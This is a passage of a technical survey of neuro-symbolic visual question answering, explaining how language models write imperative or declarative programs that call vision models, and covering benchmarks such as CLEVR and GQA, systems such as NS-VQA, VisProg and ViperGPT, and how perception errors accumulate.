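# Neuro-symbolic visual reasoning: answering questions about images with generated programs, declarative or imperative

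## Visual questions that take several steps, and programs that answer them

Neuro-symbolic visual reasoning answers questions about images by using neural networks to recognise what is in the picture and an explicit program to combine what they recognise into an answer. It is suited to compositional visual questions, whose answers require combining several simpler judgements about objects, attributes, relations or counts. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) introduces the problem with the question "Is there a brown object behind every red sphere?"

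The question rests on four predicates, a predicate being a property or relation that holds or fails to hold of objects. Three of them concern one object at a time: red(x), sphere(x) and brown(y). The fourth is a relation between two objects, behind(y, x), which holds when y is behind x. Two quantifiers, words that fix how many objects must meet a condition, tie these together. "Every" ranges over the red spheres, and the "a" in "a brown object" asks for at least one. Put together:

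*for every x: if red(x) and sphere(x), then there is some y such that brown(y) and behind(y, x)*

The English sentence leaves open two points that the formula has to settle. If the picture contains no red spheres, the formula is true by the usual convention of logic, whereas a person would more likely reply that there aren't any. The sentence could also mean that a single brown object is behind all the red spheres, which is a different formula with the quantifiers swapped.

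In a scene of ten objects, the question can draw on thirty judgements about single objects and ninety about ordered pairs. Most of these judgements are easy, but keeping track of them is difficult. A vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text and produces text, can answer at once without explicitly tracking them. *Explain Before You Answer* (Ke, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls this direct approach monolithic and reserves "compositional" for methods that go through an explicit series of intermediate steps, such as a program.

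### Generator and executor

Most program-based systems share a scheme that Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, wrote as a pair of functions. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, later restated it for programs written by language models:

z = π(q)

r = φ(x, z)

Here q is the question, z the program, x the image and r the result, which may be a word, a number or a region of the image. The program generator π produces the program, and the executor φ runs it.

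The image x enters only through φ and does not appear in the first line, so the generator writes its program from the wording of the question alone. The same program can therefore be used for any number of images. But the generator has no information about whether a particular image contains any red spheres, or whether the vision models will do better with "ball" than with "sphere".

The program generator, now usually a large language model, and the perception modules are learned. The perception modules are vision models that the program can call, such as an object detector or a VLM that receives one simple question at a time. The program itself is symbolic, written as text that a person can read and check. In most current systems, the software that runs the program is also symbolic. Programmers wrote its rules for looping, counting and logical "and", and training doesn't change them. An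 engineer can therefore locate a mistake by checking separately whether the program mistranslates the question and whether a perception module misjudged an object.

### Two styles of program

An imperative program states which steps to carry out and in what order. For the question about the red spheres it might look like this, with `find`, `is_red`, `is_brown` and `is_behind` standing for calls to perception modules:

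```
red_spheres  = [s for s in find("sphere") if is_red(s)]
brown_things = [b for b in find("object") if is_brown(b)]
for s in red_spheres:
    if not any(is_behind(b, s) for b in brown_things):
        return "no"
return "yes"
```

The program collects the red spheres, then the brown objects, then checks the spheres one by one and stops at the first with nothing brown behind it.

A declarative program states which conditions the answer must meet and leaves the search for it to the executor. Hsu, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *What's Left?*, have a language model write programs in first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some". In a notation close to theirs the same question reads:

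```
forall(x, not (red(x) and sphere(x))
          or exists(y, brown(y) and behind(y, x)))
```

Their language has no "if … then", so the program uses "not … or" instead. Each object either is not a red sphere or has something brown behind it. These two lines don't specify where to begin or when to stop. A logic solver could search for a counterexample, while the executor that Hsu and colleagues built fills in a whole table of object pairs at once.

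A program can be partly imperative and partly declarative. The `any(...)` in the Python version is a small declarative expression, since it leaves the order of checking to the interpreter, and a Python programmer could replace the whole loop with nested `all` and `any`. So "imperative" and "declarative" describe how much of the procedure the program's author has already chosen.

Systems also differ in whether their perception modules output crisp decisions or graded scores. A crisp decision is a yes-or-no or pick-one result that discards the model's uncertainty. A graded score is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the model's confidence that a predicate holds. Suppose an orange-looking sphere gets 0.55 for "red", and nothing brown stands behind it. A crisp system with a cutoff at 0.5 counts the sphere as red and answers "no", which doesn't show how narrowly the sphere passed. A graded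 system keeps the 0.55 through to the end of the computation.

The two distinctions are easy to confuse because they coincide in the best-known systems. Kamali and Kordjamshidi, for instance, contrast imperative code that relies on crisp decisions with declarative systems, and the declarative systems they discuss mostly compute with scores. Other combinations are possible. Answer-set programming, a declarative language of logical rules and constraints, ordinarily works on crisp facts, and the Python loop above could keep the lowest score instead of returning "no". So when a graded declarative system beats a crisp imperative one, we can't tell from the result alone which difference was responsible.

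### The test sets

Much of the evidence comes from a few test sets, and their contents limit what the scores can mean. One that recurs throughout is *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), which has 100,000 computer-rendered images and about a million automatically generated questions. Each image shows three to ten simple solids, which come in three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Each question comes with a program in a small fixed vocabulary. Running that program on the image's scene graph, a list of the objects with their attributes and relations, gives the correct answer.

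CLEVR also defines "behind" exactly. One object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground. This definition orders objects along a single line, so a brown object behind the rearmost red sphere is behind all of them. The two readings of the question about the red spheres therefore agree whenever there is at least one red sphere. In a photograph, where "behind" tends to mean something more local, the two readings differ.

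CLEVR-Humans pairs the CLEVR images with new questions written by people. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues asked crowdworkers for questions that a smart robot would find hard, and discarded any that at least two of three other workers got wrong. The test set has 7,145 questions. Their wording is freer than in CLEVR, and people do not always use "left" and "right" as CLEVR defines them.

Hsu and colleagues added three harder tasks on CLEVR images:

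- CLEVR-Ref asks for the object that a description picks out, such as the small cylinder to the left of a certain sphere.
- CLEVR-Puzzles asks for four objects that jointly satisfy a list of conditions. No object's own description identifies it, yet only one joint solution exists.
- CLEVR-RPM, modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices (a pattern-completion test), describes a three-by-three grid in words and asks whether the scene contains an object that fits the empty cell.

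Each of these tasks has only 100 examples, so chance alone can move a mid-range score by about five points, and small gaps between systems are weak evidence that one is better.

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) uses real photographs. Hudson and Manning generated 22 million questions about 113,000 images from human-annotated scene graphs, then cut them to a balanced set of 1.7 million in which guessing the most common answer succeeds less often. People score 89.3%, so models have less room to improve than a 100% ceiling would imply.

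The remaining sets test referring expression grounding, which means finding the object that a phrase describes. A predicted box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) describes RefCOCO as containing 142,209 expressions for 50,000 objects. Players produced these expressions in a two-person game, and the average length is under four words. RefCOCO+ is a related set that forbids location words. Another related set, RefCOCOg, comes from annotators outside the game and has phrases more than twice as long.

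The length of an expression is a poor guide to its difficulty. In *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of the RefCOCOg test expressions and found that people still picked the right object 83.7% of the time, so most of the test did not depend on how the words fit together. They built Ref-Adv from the rest by having crowdworkers reword expressions so that the target changed. For example, a chair with a purse hanging from it became the purse that hangs from the chair. ViLBERT, the strongest model they tried, scored 83.6% on the ordinary test and 70.9% on the 3,704 expressions in Ref-Adv, while people scored 96% on a sample. Later papers often call this set "RefCOCO-Adversarial", though its source is RefCOCOg.

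Ref-GTA poses the same kind of task on images from a photorealistic video game. Kamali and Kordjamshidi chose it because it is less popular. VLMs may have been trained on the well-known test sets, which makes their scores on those sets harder to trust. Published descriptions of two of the VLMs in the study do not list Ref-GTA among the training data.

### How the scheme developed

In the mid-2010s, most neural systems for answering visual questions used one fixed network for every question. A smaller line of work translated questions into logic and used fixed rules of inference to evaluate them against a purely logical description of the scene. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) took an intermediate approach in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, assembling a new network for each question from reusable parts.

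To answer "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module produces a heat map of the red regions and another produces a heat map of the circles. A third module shifts the circle map upwards, a fourth keeps its overlap with the red map, and the last checks whether anything is left. The modules learn together from questions and answers, with no labels for what each should do. The paper describing the approach calls it "crucially not logical", because every intermediate result is a continuous map.

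This removed the need for one network to handle every question, but the layouts still came from an off-the-shelf grammatical parser and hand-written rules. When Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues tried a successor of the method on a sample of CLEVR questions, the rules produced no layout for 28.9% of them, compared with 7.8% of the simpler questions the rules had been tuned for.

Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues replaced the parser with a learned generator, a recurrent network that reads the question and writes out a list of functions. Their executor was still neural, with one small trained module per function. Learning both at once was hard because the generator had to produce correct programs for functions that did not yet work. They first trained the generator on a limited number of correct programs, then trained the executor on the generator's output, and finally tuned the two together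 by trial and error, rewarding programs that led to right answers. Supervised with all 700,000 training programs, the system reached 96.9% accuracy on CLEVR, compared with 92.6% for human workers. It reached 95.4% with 18,000 programs and 88.6% with 9,000.

A version trained only on short questions scored 95.9% on short questions but only 55.3% on long ones, because the generator wrote programs that were too short. The list of functions was also fixed, and no program built from it could answer "What color is the object with a unique shape?" The authors suggested that adding loops and if-then branches would make such a program possible.

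*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) changed the executor next. Its vision networks converted the image into a table of objects with their shape, size, colour, material and position, and deterministic Python functions then ran the program over that table. The system, NS-VQA, scored 99.8% on CLEVR after training on 270 example programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 question templates, followed by trial-and-error tuning on question-answer pairs. With 90 example programs, it scored 74.4%. It therefore no longer needed thousands of annotated programs, or opaque neural modules to run them.

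The separation between vision and program made one failure easier to fix. On a variant of CLEVR that swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders between training and test, NS-VQA's accuracy dropped to 63.9%. Yi and colleagues traced the fault to the vision side, which had learned to infer shape from colour. When they gave it greyscale images for judging shape and left the program side unchanged, accuracy rose to 98.4%.

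The 99.8% accuracy, however, was measured in a closed world, where the table has a column for every property a question can mention. On CLEVR-Humans, NS-VQA peaked at 67.8%, barely above the 2017 system's 66.6%. It also has no direct way to express the question about the red spheres, even though the table contains all the facts needed to answer it. Its `relate_behind` function takes a single object and returns everything behind it, and no function repeats that test for each object in a list.

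Language models removed that limit from late 2022 onwards, when VisProg and then ViperGPT used them to write Python-style programs that call vision models step by step. For ViperGPT, Surís and colleagues give the model a description of the available functions and a few examples, and it writes ordinary Python, including loops and branches, without training for the task. Hsu and colleagues obtained logic programs in much the same way, using prompt examples about cats and apples that avoid the concepts in the tests. The survey by Ke and colleagues, which covers the field up to June 2026, describes language models that call vision tools as an early stage, with later stages moving more of the reasoning into the VLM itself.

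The function list and the supply of example programs no longer limit the generator much. It can write licking(x, y) as easily as red(x), so the difficulty shifts to the perception modules, which must return a usable result for any predicate it writes.

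## What the perception modules hand to the program

A system can run its perception modules before a question arrives, after it arrives but before the program starts, or while the program is running. The timing affects how much vision work each question requires and whether the program can get a fact that the modules had not already extracted.

### A full scene graph, built before the question

NS-VQA's table of objects is a full scene graph, because its vision networks describe every object in a CLEVR image whatever the question turns out to be. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, describe a CLEVR system that does the same with the object detector YOLOv5. It passes the result to a logic solver as a list of facts, one for each object. The fact for a small green rubber cube reads:

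```
obj(0,129,121,rubber,green,cube,small).
```

The first number identifies the object and the next two give the centre of its box in pixels. One pass of the detector fills the list, which can then be used for any number of questions about the image. This is easy with CLEVR, whose solids have only 96 combinations of attributes. Hadl (2023) points out in *GS-VQA* that a detector can treat each combination as its own class, and that the relations follow from the positions of the boxes.

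Photographs need a much larger vocabulary. Visual Genome, the collection of annotated photographs behind GQA, contains about 33,000 object categories, 68,000 attributes and 42,000 relations. Twenty objects form 380 ordered pairs, so checking every relation on every pair would take about 16 million judgements. A real system has to reduce the vocabulary, and its graph lacks whatever the designers left out.

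A scene graph may also lack small parts of objects. In *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation* (2024), an agent learning to recognise kinds of truck starts from a scene graph of the salient objects. It then searches the image again for a part, such as a dumper, if finding one would help to identify the truck.

### A partial scene graph, built for the question

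Hadl's system, GS-VQA, was developed in Vienna for GQA and extracts only what the question mentions. Suppose the question asks on which side of a standing person in a helmet the umpire is. The system proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the relevant concepts off the structured form of the question. Here they are the classes helmet, person and umpire, the attribute category pose, and the relations "wearing", "to the left of" and "to the right of".
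2. OWL-ViT, a detector that accepts class names as text, looks for those classes. For a broad class such as "person" it tries the most specific subclasses, such as "baseball player", in case the answer has to name the object. It keeps up to five detections per class.
3. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, compares two captions for each object. One is neutral ("a blurry photo of a van") and the other adds the attribute ("a blurry photo of a red van"). The better the second caption fits relative to the first, the closer the attribute's score is to 1. For a relation, CLIP looks at a crop around both objects and compares, say, "woman and van" with "woman driving van".

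The median question took 0.72 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The detector saves no time when the question doesn't restrict the search. "What is the man holding?" doesn't name a class for the answer, so the detector has to look for everything. All 266 questions that took longer than four seconds involved either an open-ended relation like this one or finding what two objects have in common. The system answered 8.6% of open-ended relation questions correctly, compared with 39.5% of all questions.

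A partial graph can also miss an object that the question does name. If OWL-ViT finds no object of a required class, the solver cannot answer the question, which happened for 294 of the 7,928 open questions.

GS-VQA scores 39.5%, and most of the shortfall must come from the vision side. The system starts from GQA's own structured version of each question, so it can't misread the wording. According to Eiter and colleagues, the logic program always reaches the correct answer when the information about the scene and the question is perfect. The rest of the shortfall comes from some near-synonyms that the scoring counts as wrong and a few solver timeouts.

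Hadl's separate test of CLIP supports this. Half the statements in each test set were true, so guessing would score 50%. CLIP judged 82.9% of statements correctly for object classes, 65.9% for attributes and 56.3% for relations. Replacing CLIP with simple bounding-box geometry for the common spatial relations raised accuracy from 49.8% to 66.4% on questions that offer a choice between two relations.

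### Calls made while the program runs

The program can also request each fact when it needs it. To find the colour of a counter, a ViperGPT program calls a detector to locate the counter, then crops the image to that box and queries a VLM with "What color is this?" The next query can depend on the reply, so the program doesn't need a list of concepts in advance.

The amount of computation depends on the path the program takes, and a long loop can mean many calls to a large model. The calls also cover only objects the system has already located. Kamali and Kordjamshidi take the object names from the question and pass them to a detector called Grounding DINO, which proposes boxes before the program starts. If the detector misses the only brown object, later checks for brown objects cannot find it.

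Cropping can remove information too. A crop of a wooden table leg may show only a brown block, as Hadl notes, so GS-VQA adds a wide margin around small objects.

### What each form of output leaves out

| Output | Example | What the program no longer has |
|---|---|---|
| List of boxes | three boxes labelled "sphere" | anything outside the boxes, and the exact outline of each object |
| Yes or no | "yes" to "Is it red?" | how close the decision was |
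| Text | "cube" | the other likely answers and their probabilities |
| Graded score | 0.55 for "red" | what the object might be instead, such as orange |

Text causes another problem because programs compare strings exactly. A program may contain the test `if query("What shape is it?") == "cube"`, which fails if the VLM replies "square" or "box". When Kamali and Kordjamshidi used a language model to grade answers on CLEVR, they told it to treat "square" and "cube" as the same, and "shiny" and "metal" as the same, but `==` treats the words in each pair as different.

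### Turning "Yes" and "No" into a score

A VLM generates text in small units called tokens. Before it chooses one, it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a token t with logit z(t) is

P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. To score a predicate, Kamali and Kordjamshidi phrase it as a question, such as "Is the object in the red bounding box blue?", and compare only the probabilities of the two possible answers:

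s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The large sum is the same in every term and cancels, leaving

s = exp(z(Yes)) / (exp(z(Yes)) + exp(z(No))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), with d = z(Yes) − z(No).

So the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 0.2 gives 0.55, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

The cancellation also hides how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" at all. If "Yes" has a probability of 55% and "No" 45%, the score is 0.55, and it is still 0.55 if they have 1.1% and 0.9% and the model was about to begin with another word. Spelling matters too, because "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are different tokens. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of the variants of each answer that appear among the five most probable first tokens.

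A number between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a reliable probability. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) applied the same two-answer formula to the question of whether an image is safe, using seven VLMs and 15 equivalent wordings. Across wordings, the score for a given input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and test set. For a typical wording, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points.

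"Unsafe" is a vaguer description of an image than "red" is of a ball, so scores for simple predicates may well vary less between wordings. But even with half that spread, a score of 0.55 could easily drop below 0.5 under another wording. Averaging over several wordings helps. Three wordings gave 60% of the improvement that all 15 gave, and took three times as many calls as a single wording.

The errors may also be biased toward one answer. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on yes-or-no questions about dialogues between two people with different maps. When the model saw both maps, its confidence was off by about 9 points on average if the true answer was "yes", and by about 40 points if it was "no". If the same bias carries over to object relations, it would affect most pairs of objects in a picture, because the true answer to whether one is licking, holding or wearing the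 other is usually "no".

### Boxes as prompts, and the number of calls

A VLM given a whole image must be told which object the question is about. Kamali and Kordjamshidi draw a red box around that object and, for a relation, a green box around the second object. The model can then judge, for example, whether one boxed person is talking to the other, with the surroundings still in view. The idea predates current VLMs. *VSA4VQA* (2024), which uses CLIP to check attributes in photographs, cites a 2023 finding that a red circle around the relevant part of an image improves CLIP's performance.

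The style of the mark can affect the answer. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, varied the colour, shape, size and label position of marks on otherwise identical test questions, and accuracy changed by up to 21%. No style was best for all nine VLMs. Results obtained with red and green boxes may therefore not hold for other kinds of marks.

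With N candidate boxes, a property needs N scores and a relation needs an N×N table. In a scene of ten objects, the question about the red spheres takes 120 judgements, or 130 scores if the table includes the useless pairing of each object with itself. Counted the same way, a scene of twenty objects needs 460 scores.

The Python loop from the introduction needs far fewer perception results. Suppose the detector finds ten objects, including four spheres, and that two of the spheres are red and three of the objects are brown. The loop checks four spheres for red, ten objects for brown and at most six pairs for "behind". However, a single wrong "no" to "Is it red?" removes a sphere from the list, so the program never checks what is behind it.

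CLIP encodes images and phrases separately, so GS-VQA can encode each crop once and compare it with many phrases. A VLM processes the picture, the drawn box and the question together, so it must run again for each combination. Kamali and Kordjamshidi avoid many VLM calls by computing common spatial relations such as "left" and "behind" from the boxes and an estimated depth map.

### How accurate the single judgements are

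Kamali and Kordjamshidi tested the VLMs on single predicates with yes-or-no questions. They generated questions from the annotations of 200 CLEVR scenes and sampled 1,000 more from 200 annotated Visual Genome photographs. Because the objects came from the annotations, the test does not measure errors caused by a detector missing objects. The table gives micro F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds. "Micro" means that all questions are pooled, so frequent concepts count for more.

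| Images | Model | Attribute | Class | Relation | Spatial | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | InternVL2.5-8B | 97.25 | 90.00 | 90.94 | 89.82 | 94.54 |
| CLEVR | Ovis1.6-9B | 95.87 | 91.98 | 87.91 | 86.83 | 90.35 |
| CLEVR | Qwen2VL-7B | 89.27 | 82.21 | 80.04 | 89.53 | 86.59 |
| Visual Genome | InternVL2.5-8B | 89.37 | 81.76 | 82.35 | 93.42 | 90.41 |
| Visual Genome | Ovis1.6-9B | 86.75 | 80.42 | 80.00 | 93.39 | 88.19 |
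| Visual Genome | Qwen2VL-7B | 83.45 | 83.28 | 83.02 | 94.41 | 90.77 |

All three models date from 2024, so current ones may score higher. The overall score hides large differences between concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, InternVL2.5 scores at least 0.98 on every CLEVR colour and 1.000 on "red", so the red outline doesn't seem to confuse it. Comparisons between objects are harder. On "same size", InternVL2.5 scores 0.951, Ovis1.6 0.794 and Qwen2VL 0.604. InternVL2.5 does worse on "same colour", at 0.840. Scores for "behind" range from 0.836 to 0.877 across the three models.

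In the photographs, "left of" and "right of" score between 0.94 and 0.98, which helps explain the high spatial totals. The scores for "in" are between 0.42 and 0.50, and those for "on" are between 0.64 and 0.73. Each word's score is based on few examples, because the 1,000 questions are spread over so many concepts, but "in" is near the bottom for all three models.

### How errors add up

Suppose that a question needs 20 judgements, that each is correct with probability 0.945, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are correct is

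0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.32.

At the Visual Genome level of 0.904, the probability that every fact is correct is about 0.13. By this estimate, a perception module that scores very well on single questions would give the program a set of facts with no errors less than a third of the time.

The calculation treats an F1 score as accuracy, but F1 ignores correct "no" answers. If 20 of 100 statements are true, and a model finds 18 of them and wrongly marks two others as true, its F1 is 0.90 but its accuracy is 0.96. With a different mix of true and false statements, accuracy can also be lower than F1.

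Errors aren't independent. A model that confuses cyan with blue will do so repeatedly, and a cluttered picture can cause several wrong judgements at once. When errors cluster, more questions have no errors. In the extreme case, where the judgements about each question are either all right or all wrong, 94.5% of the questions would have none.

Many errors also don't change the answer. If the program is looking for a brown object behind a red sphere, mistaking a green cube in the foreground for a grey one makes no difference. In a count, a missed object and a false alarm cancel out. Kamali and Kordjamshidi's full system, which combines Python control flow with graded logic, answered 92.65% of CLEVR questions correctly with InternVL2.5, even though many require more than 20 judgements. The 32% therefore indicates how quickly errors accumulate, but it is a poor estimate of how often the answer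 is wrong.

### Perception Programs: tool outputs rewritten as text

Some vision tools return a picture instead of a list or a score. A depth estimator, for instance, produces a map in which brightness stands for distance. In *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that VLMs read such pictures badly, and propose converting them into structured text called Perception Programs. The VLM reads this text along with the image and the question. Despite the name, a Perception Program has no steps and needs no executor.

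For depth, the method divides the map into a grid and records the smallest and largest depth value in each cell. It then compares the averages of neighbouring cells and notes which is in front if the difference exceeds a small margin. With invented values, part of the text might look like this:

```
- patch: 1
  location: [166, 166]
  depth_range: [0.62, 0.81]
relations:
  - [patch 1, in-front-of, patch 2]
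```

Locations run from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the size of the image. Other tools fill the same template. An object detector supplies labels, boxes and confidence scores. An optical-flow tool, which tracks movement between two frames, supplies "left" or "right" for each cell, so detail within a cell is lost.

Janjua and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual judgements that people make almost at a glance. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT-5 Mini without further training.

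| Task | Image and question only | With the tool's raw output | With the Perception Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of camera movement | 41.35 | 45.11 | 86.47 |
| Relative depth | 52.42 | 65.05 | 81.45 |
| Matching points in two views | 76.74 | 75.58 | 94.19 |
| Jigsaw | 76.00 | 66.00 | 91.33 |
| Object localisation | 58.20 | 59.02 | 93.44 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.24 | 53.24 | 64.03 |

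The raw output gave a clear benefit only with depth, and it made results worse on the jigsaw. To check whether GPT-5 Mini could read a depth map, Janjua and colleagues showed it five worked examples and asked it to write the depth ranges itself. It ordered the cells by distance reasonably well on a 3×3 grid, but its ordering was close to random on finer grids.

The gains come partly from what the Perception Programs contain, not just from their format. They include the coordinates of the points marked in the image. When the task is to match points in two views, a rule that ignores the image and picks the candidate nearest to the original position gets 85% right, more than GPT-5 Mini got from the images. In the jigsaw task, the text gives a similarity score for each edge of the two candidate pieces, so the model has little to do beyond comparing numbers.

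A model also has to be able to use the text. InternVL3.5-2B, the smallest model tested, scored 39.5% at matching points with a Perception Program and 41.9% with the raw output. That gap means little, because BLINK has only about 100 examples per task, as Feng and colleagues point out. The 4B version gained more than 20 points on the same task.

A model can also write and run code to process the text instead of interpreting it directly. It did this when Janjua and colleagues modified Visual Sketchpad, an earlier system in which a language model calls vision tools as it reasons. They replaced some of the system's tool outputs with Perception Programs and added a tool for looking up the coordinates of the marked points. With GPT-5 Mini, the average on the depth task rose from 63.7% to 81.5%.

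## Python-style programs that call vision models step by step

VisProg and ViperGPT appeared within four months of each other. They differ mainly in how much of a programming language their generated programs can use.

### VisProg: one module call per line

Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, prompted the language model GPT-3 almost entirely with worked examples, each pairing a question with a hand-written program. The new question comes last, and GPT-3 continues the pattern by writing a program for it. For GQA, they wrote programs for 31 training questions and put up to 24 of these examples in a prompt. The prompt doesn't explain what the modules do, so GPT-3 has to infer that from their names and from how the examples use them.

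In VisProg's notation, a program for "Is the kettle red?" could look like this:

```
BOX0    = Loc(image=IMAGE, object='kettle')
IMAGE0  = Crop(image=IMAGE, bbox=BOX0)
ANSWER0 = Vqa(image=IMAGE0, question='Which colour is it?')
ANSWER1 = Eval("'yes' if {ANSWER0} == 'red' else 'no'")
RESULT  = ANSWER1
```

Each line except the last calls one module and stores the result under a new name. `Loc` runs the detector OWL-ViT, `Crop` cuts out the box, and `Vqa` asks ViLT, a small VLM, a question. `Eval` evaluates a Python expression after replacing the names in braces with their stored values.

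The interpreter keeps these values in a table of variables, which initially holds only the image. It reads a line, looks up the inputs, runs the module and adds the output to the table, where any later line can use it. Programs have no loops, and any "if" has to fit inside an `Eval` expression. The number of steps is therefore fixed before the program runs, and a program can't repeat a check for each object the detector finds.

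Each module also produces an HTML snippet showing its inputs and output, and the interpreter joins the snippets into a visual record of the run. If the answer about the kettle is wrong, the record shows whether `Loc` put its box around a teapot or ViLT output "orange" for a red kettle.

Gupta and Kembhavi tested how useful this record was on two other tasks, naming people and objects in pictures and editing images on request. They looked at where a run had gone wrong and reworded the instruction, for instance by asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". The F1 score for naming rose from 63.7 to 75.7, and accuracy in editing rose from 59.8% to 66.4%. Both scores came from the same instructions before and after rewording, so the gains show what a user can achieve by checking results and trying again, and the system itself was no better at new instructions.

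### ViperGPT: documented functions and ordinary Python

The prompt that Surís and colleagues wrote for ViperGPT looks like the documentation of a software library. Its main class, `ImagePatch`, represents a crop of the image and the coordinates of its borders. For each function, the prompt gives a signature, which lists the input and output types, and a docstring, which describes the function in plain English. For example, the signature `find(object_name: str) -> List[ImagePatch]` means `find` takes a name and returns a list of crops. Most docstrings also include a short example program.

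The prompt leaves out the code that runs the vision models. This saves space and lets an engineer replace a model without changing the prompt. In the original system, `find` runs the detector GLIP, `verify_property` runs the image-text matching model X-VLM, `compute_depth` runs the depth estimator MiDaS, and `simple_query` queries the VLM BLIP-2. `llm_query` queries GPT-3 for facts that aren't in the picture.

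ViperGPT uses Codex, a language model trained on code, to write a Python function that the standard Python interpreter runs, so it needs no separate modules for loops, sorting or arithmetic. Loops also let the number of steps depend on the picture. When asked for a drink with zero alcohol, ViperGPT wrote a loop that goes through the detected drinks, uses BLIP-2 to identify each one and GPT-3 to check whether it contains alcohol, and returns the first drink for which GPT-3 answers "no".

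### The muffin program and its faults

One of the questions that Surís and colleagues use to introduce ViperGPT is how many muffins each kid can have for it to be fair. With shortened variable names, the generated program reads:

```
def execute_command(image):
    patch   = ImagePatch(image)
    muffins = patch.find("muffin")
    kids    = patch.find("kid")
    return str(len(muffins) // len(kids))
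```

In the example picture, the first call to `find` returns eight crops and the second returns two. The program then computes 8 // 2, where `//` divides and rounds down to a whole number, and returns "4". Python does the division rather than a vision model, and no language model needs the picture as input.

Small changes to the inputs or the code lead to quite different failures:

| What happens | Result | Where the fault lies |
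|---|---|---|
| The detector finds seven of the eight muffins | "3" | Perception |
| The detector misses both children | Division-by-zero error | Perception, and a missing check in the program |
| The program divides children by muffins | "0" | Program |
| There really are seven muffins, and the children would share the last one | "3" instead of 3½ | Meaning of the question |

The first and last rows give the same wrong answer, but a better detector would correct only the first. In the last row, every box is right, and the mistake is assuming that a fair share must be a whole number. Only the division by zero stops the program. The other three failures produce answers that look normal.

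The error can also occur when the detector is right, if the picture contains no children and the question wrongly assumes that it does. A careful program would test for an empty list first. The original muffin program may have done so, because Surís and colleagues removed error handling from the programs they print. The example programs in ViperGPT's prompt for GQA often include such a test and pass the whole question to BLIP-2 if the list is empty.

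Sometimes the meaning of a question depends on facts that the question doesn't include. When ViperGPT is asked for the car in the correct lane, it can't determine which side of the road is correct. Surís and colleagues added the picture's location, the US or the UK, as a comment in the prompt, and Codex reversed the comparison in the program to match.

### Early commitment

The muffin program uses every crop that `find` returns. Many generated programs instead choose one object near the start and base every later line on it. This is early commitment, a choice that the rest of the program can't revise. Kamali and Kordjamshidi see it as a general weakness of VisProg and ViperGPT, because one misidentified object can make the whole chain of steps fail.

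ViperGPT's own prompt gives the language model an example of picking the first match when there may be several. The example program answers whether there is a backpack to the right of the man. It looks for men, notes in a comment that the question assumes only one, and then uses `man_patches[0]`, the first item in the list. It checks for an empty list but not for a second man. The docstring of `find` doesn't specify an order, so it gives no reason to choose the first man over any other.

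Suppose a picture shows a laptop with a cup on either side, and the question is "Is there a cup to the left of the laptop?" The laptop's centre is at 400 pixels from the left edge. The detector returns the right-hand cup first, at 620 pixels, and then the left-hand one, at 150. A program with the usual indexing would be:

```
cup    = patch.find("cup")[0]
laptop = patch.find("laptop")[0]
return bool_to_yesno(cup.horizontal_center < laptop.horizontal_center)
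```

It compares 620 with 400 and returns "no". Both detections are correct, and so is the comparison, but the program has thrown away the cup that matters. A loop keeps it:

```
laptop = patch.find("laptop")[0]
for cup in patch.find("cup"):
    if cup.horizontal_center < laptop.horizontal_center:
        return "yes"
return "no"
```

This version rejects the first cup, goes on to the second and returns "yes". It still takes the first laptop, which works if there is only one. With several laptops, the program would need a second loop or a way to decide which laptop the question refers to.

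Generated code tends to commit early, and the examples in ViperGPT's prompt reinforce this tendency, but Python doesn't require it. The prompt even contains loops like this one, and the backpack example goes through all the backpacks after settling on a single man.

A loop can't recover an object missing from the detector's list, such as a half-hidden cup whose confidence falls just below the cutoff. `verify_property` also returns only true or false, and the documentation of `ImagePatch` mentions no confidence score, so a generated program has no score to use in reconsidering a close case. This is a design choice, since the functions could return the scores as well.

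Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, found the same problem in VisProg, which stores only the most probable output of each vision model. They keep all the candidate boxes and add up what each contributes to an answer:

P(answer) = Σₖ P(answer | crop k) · P(box k)

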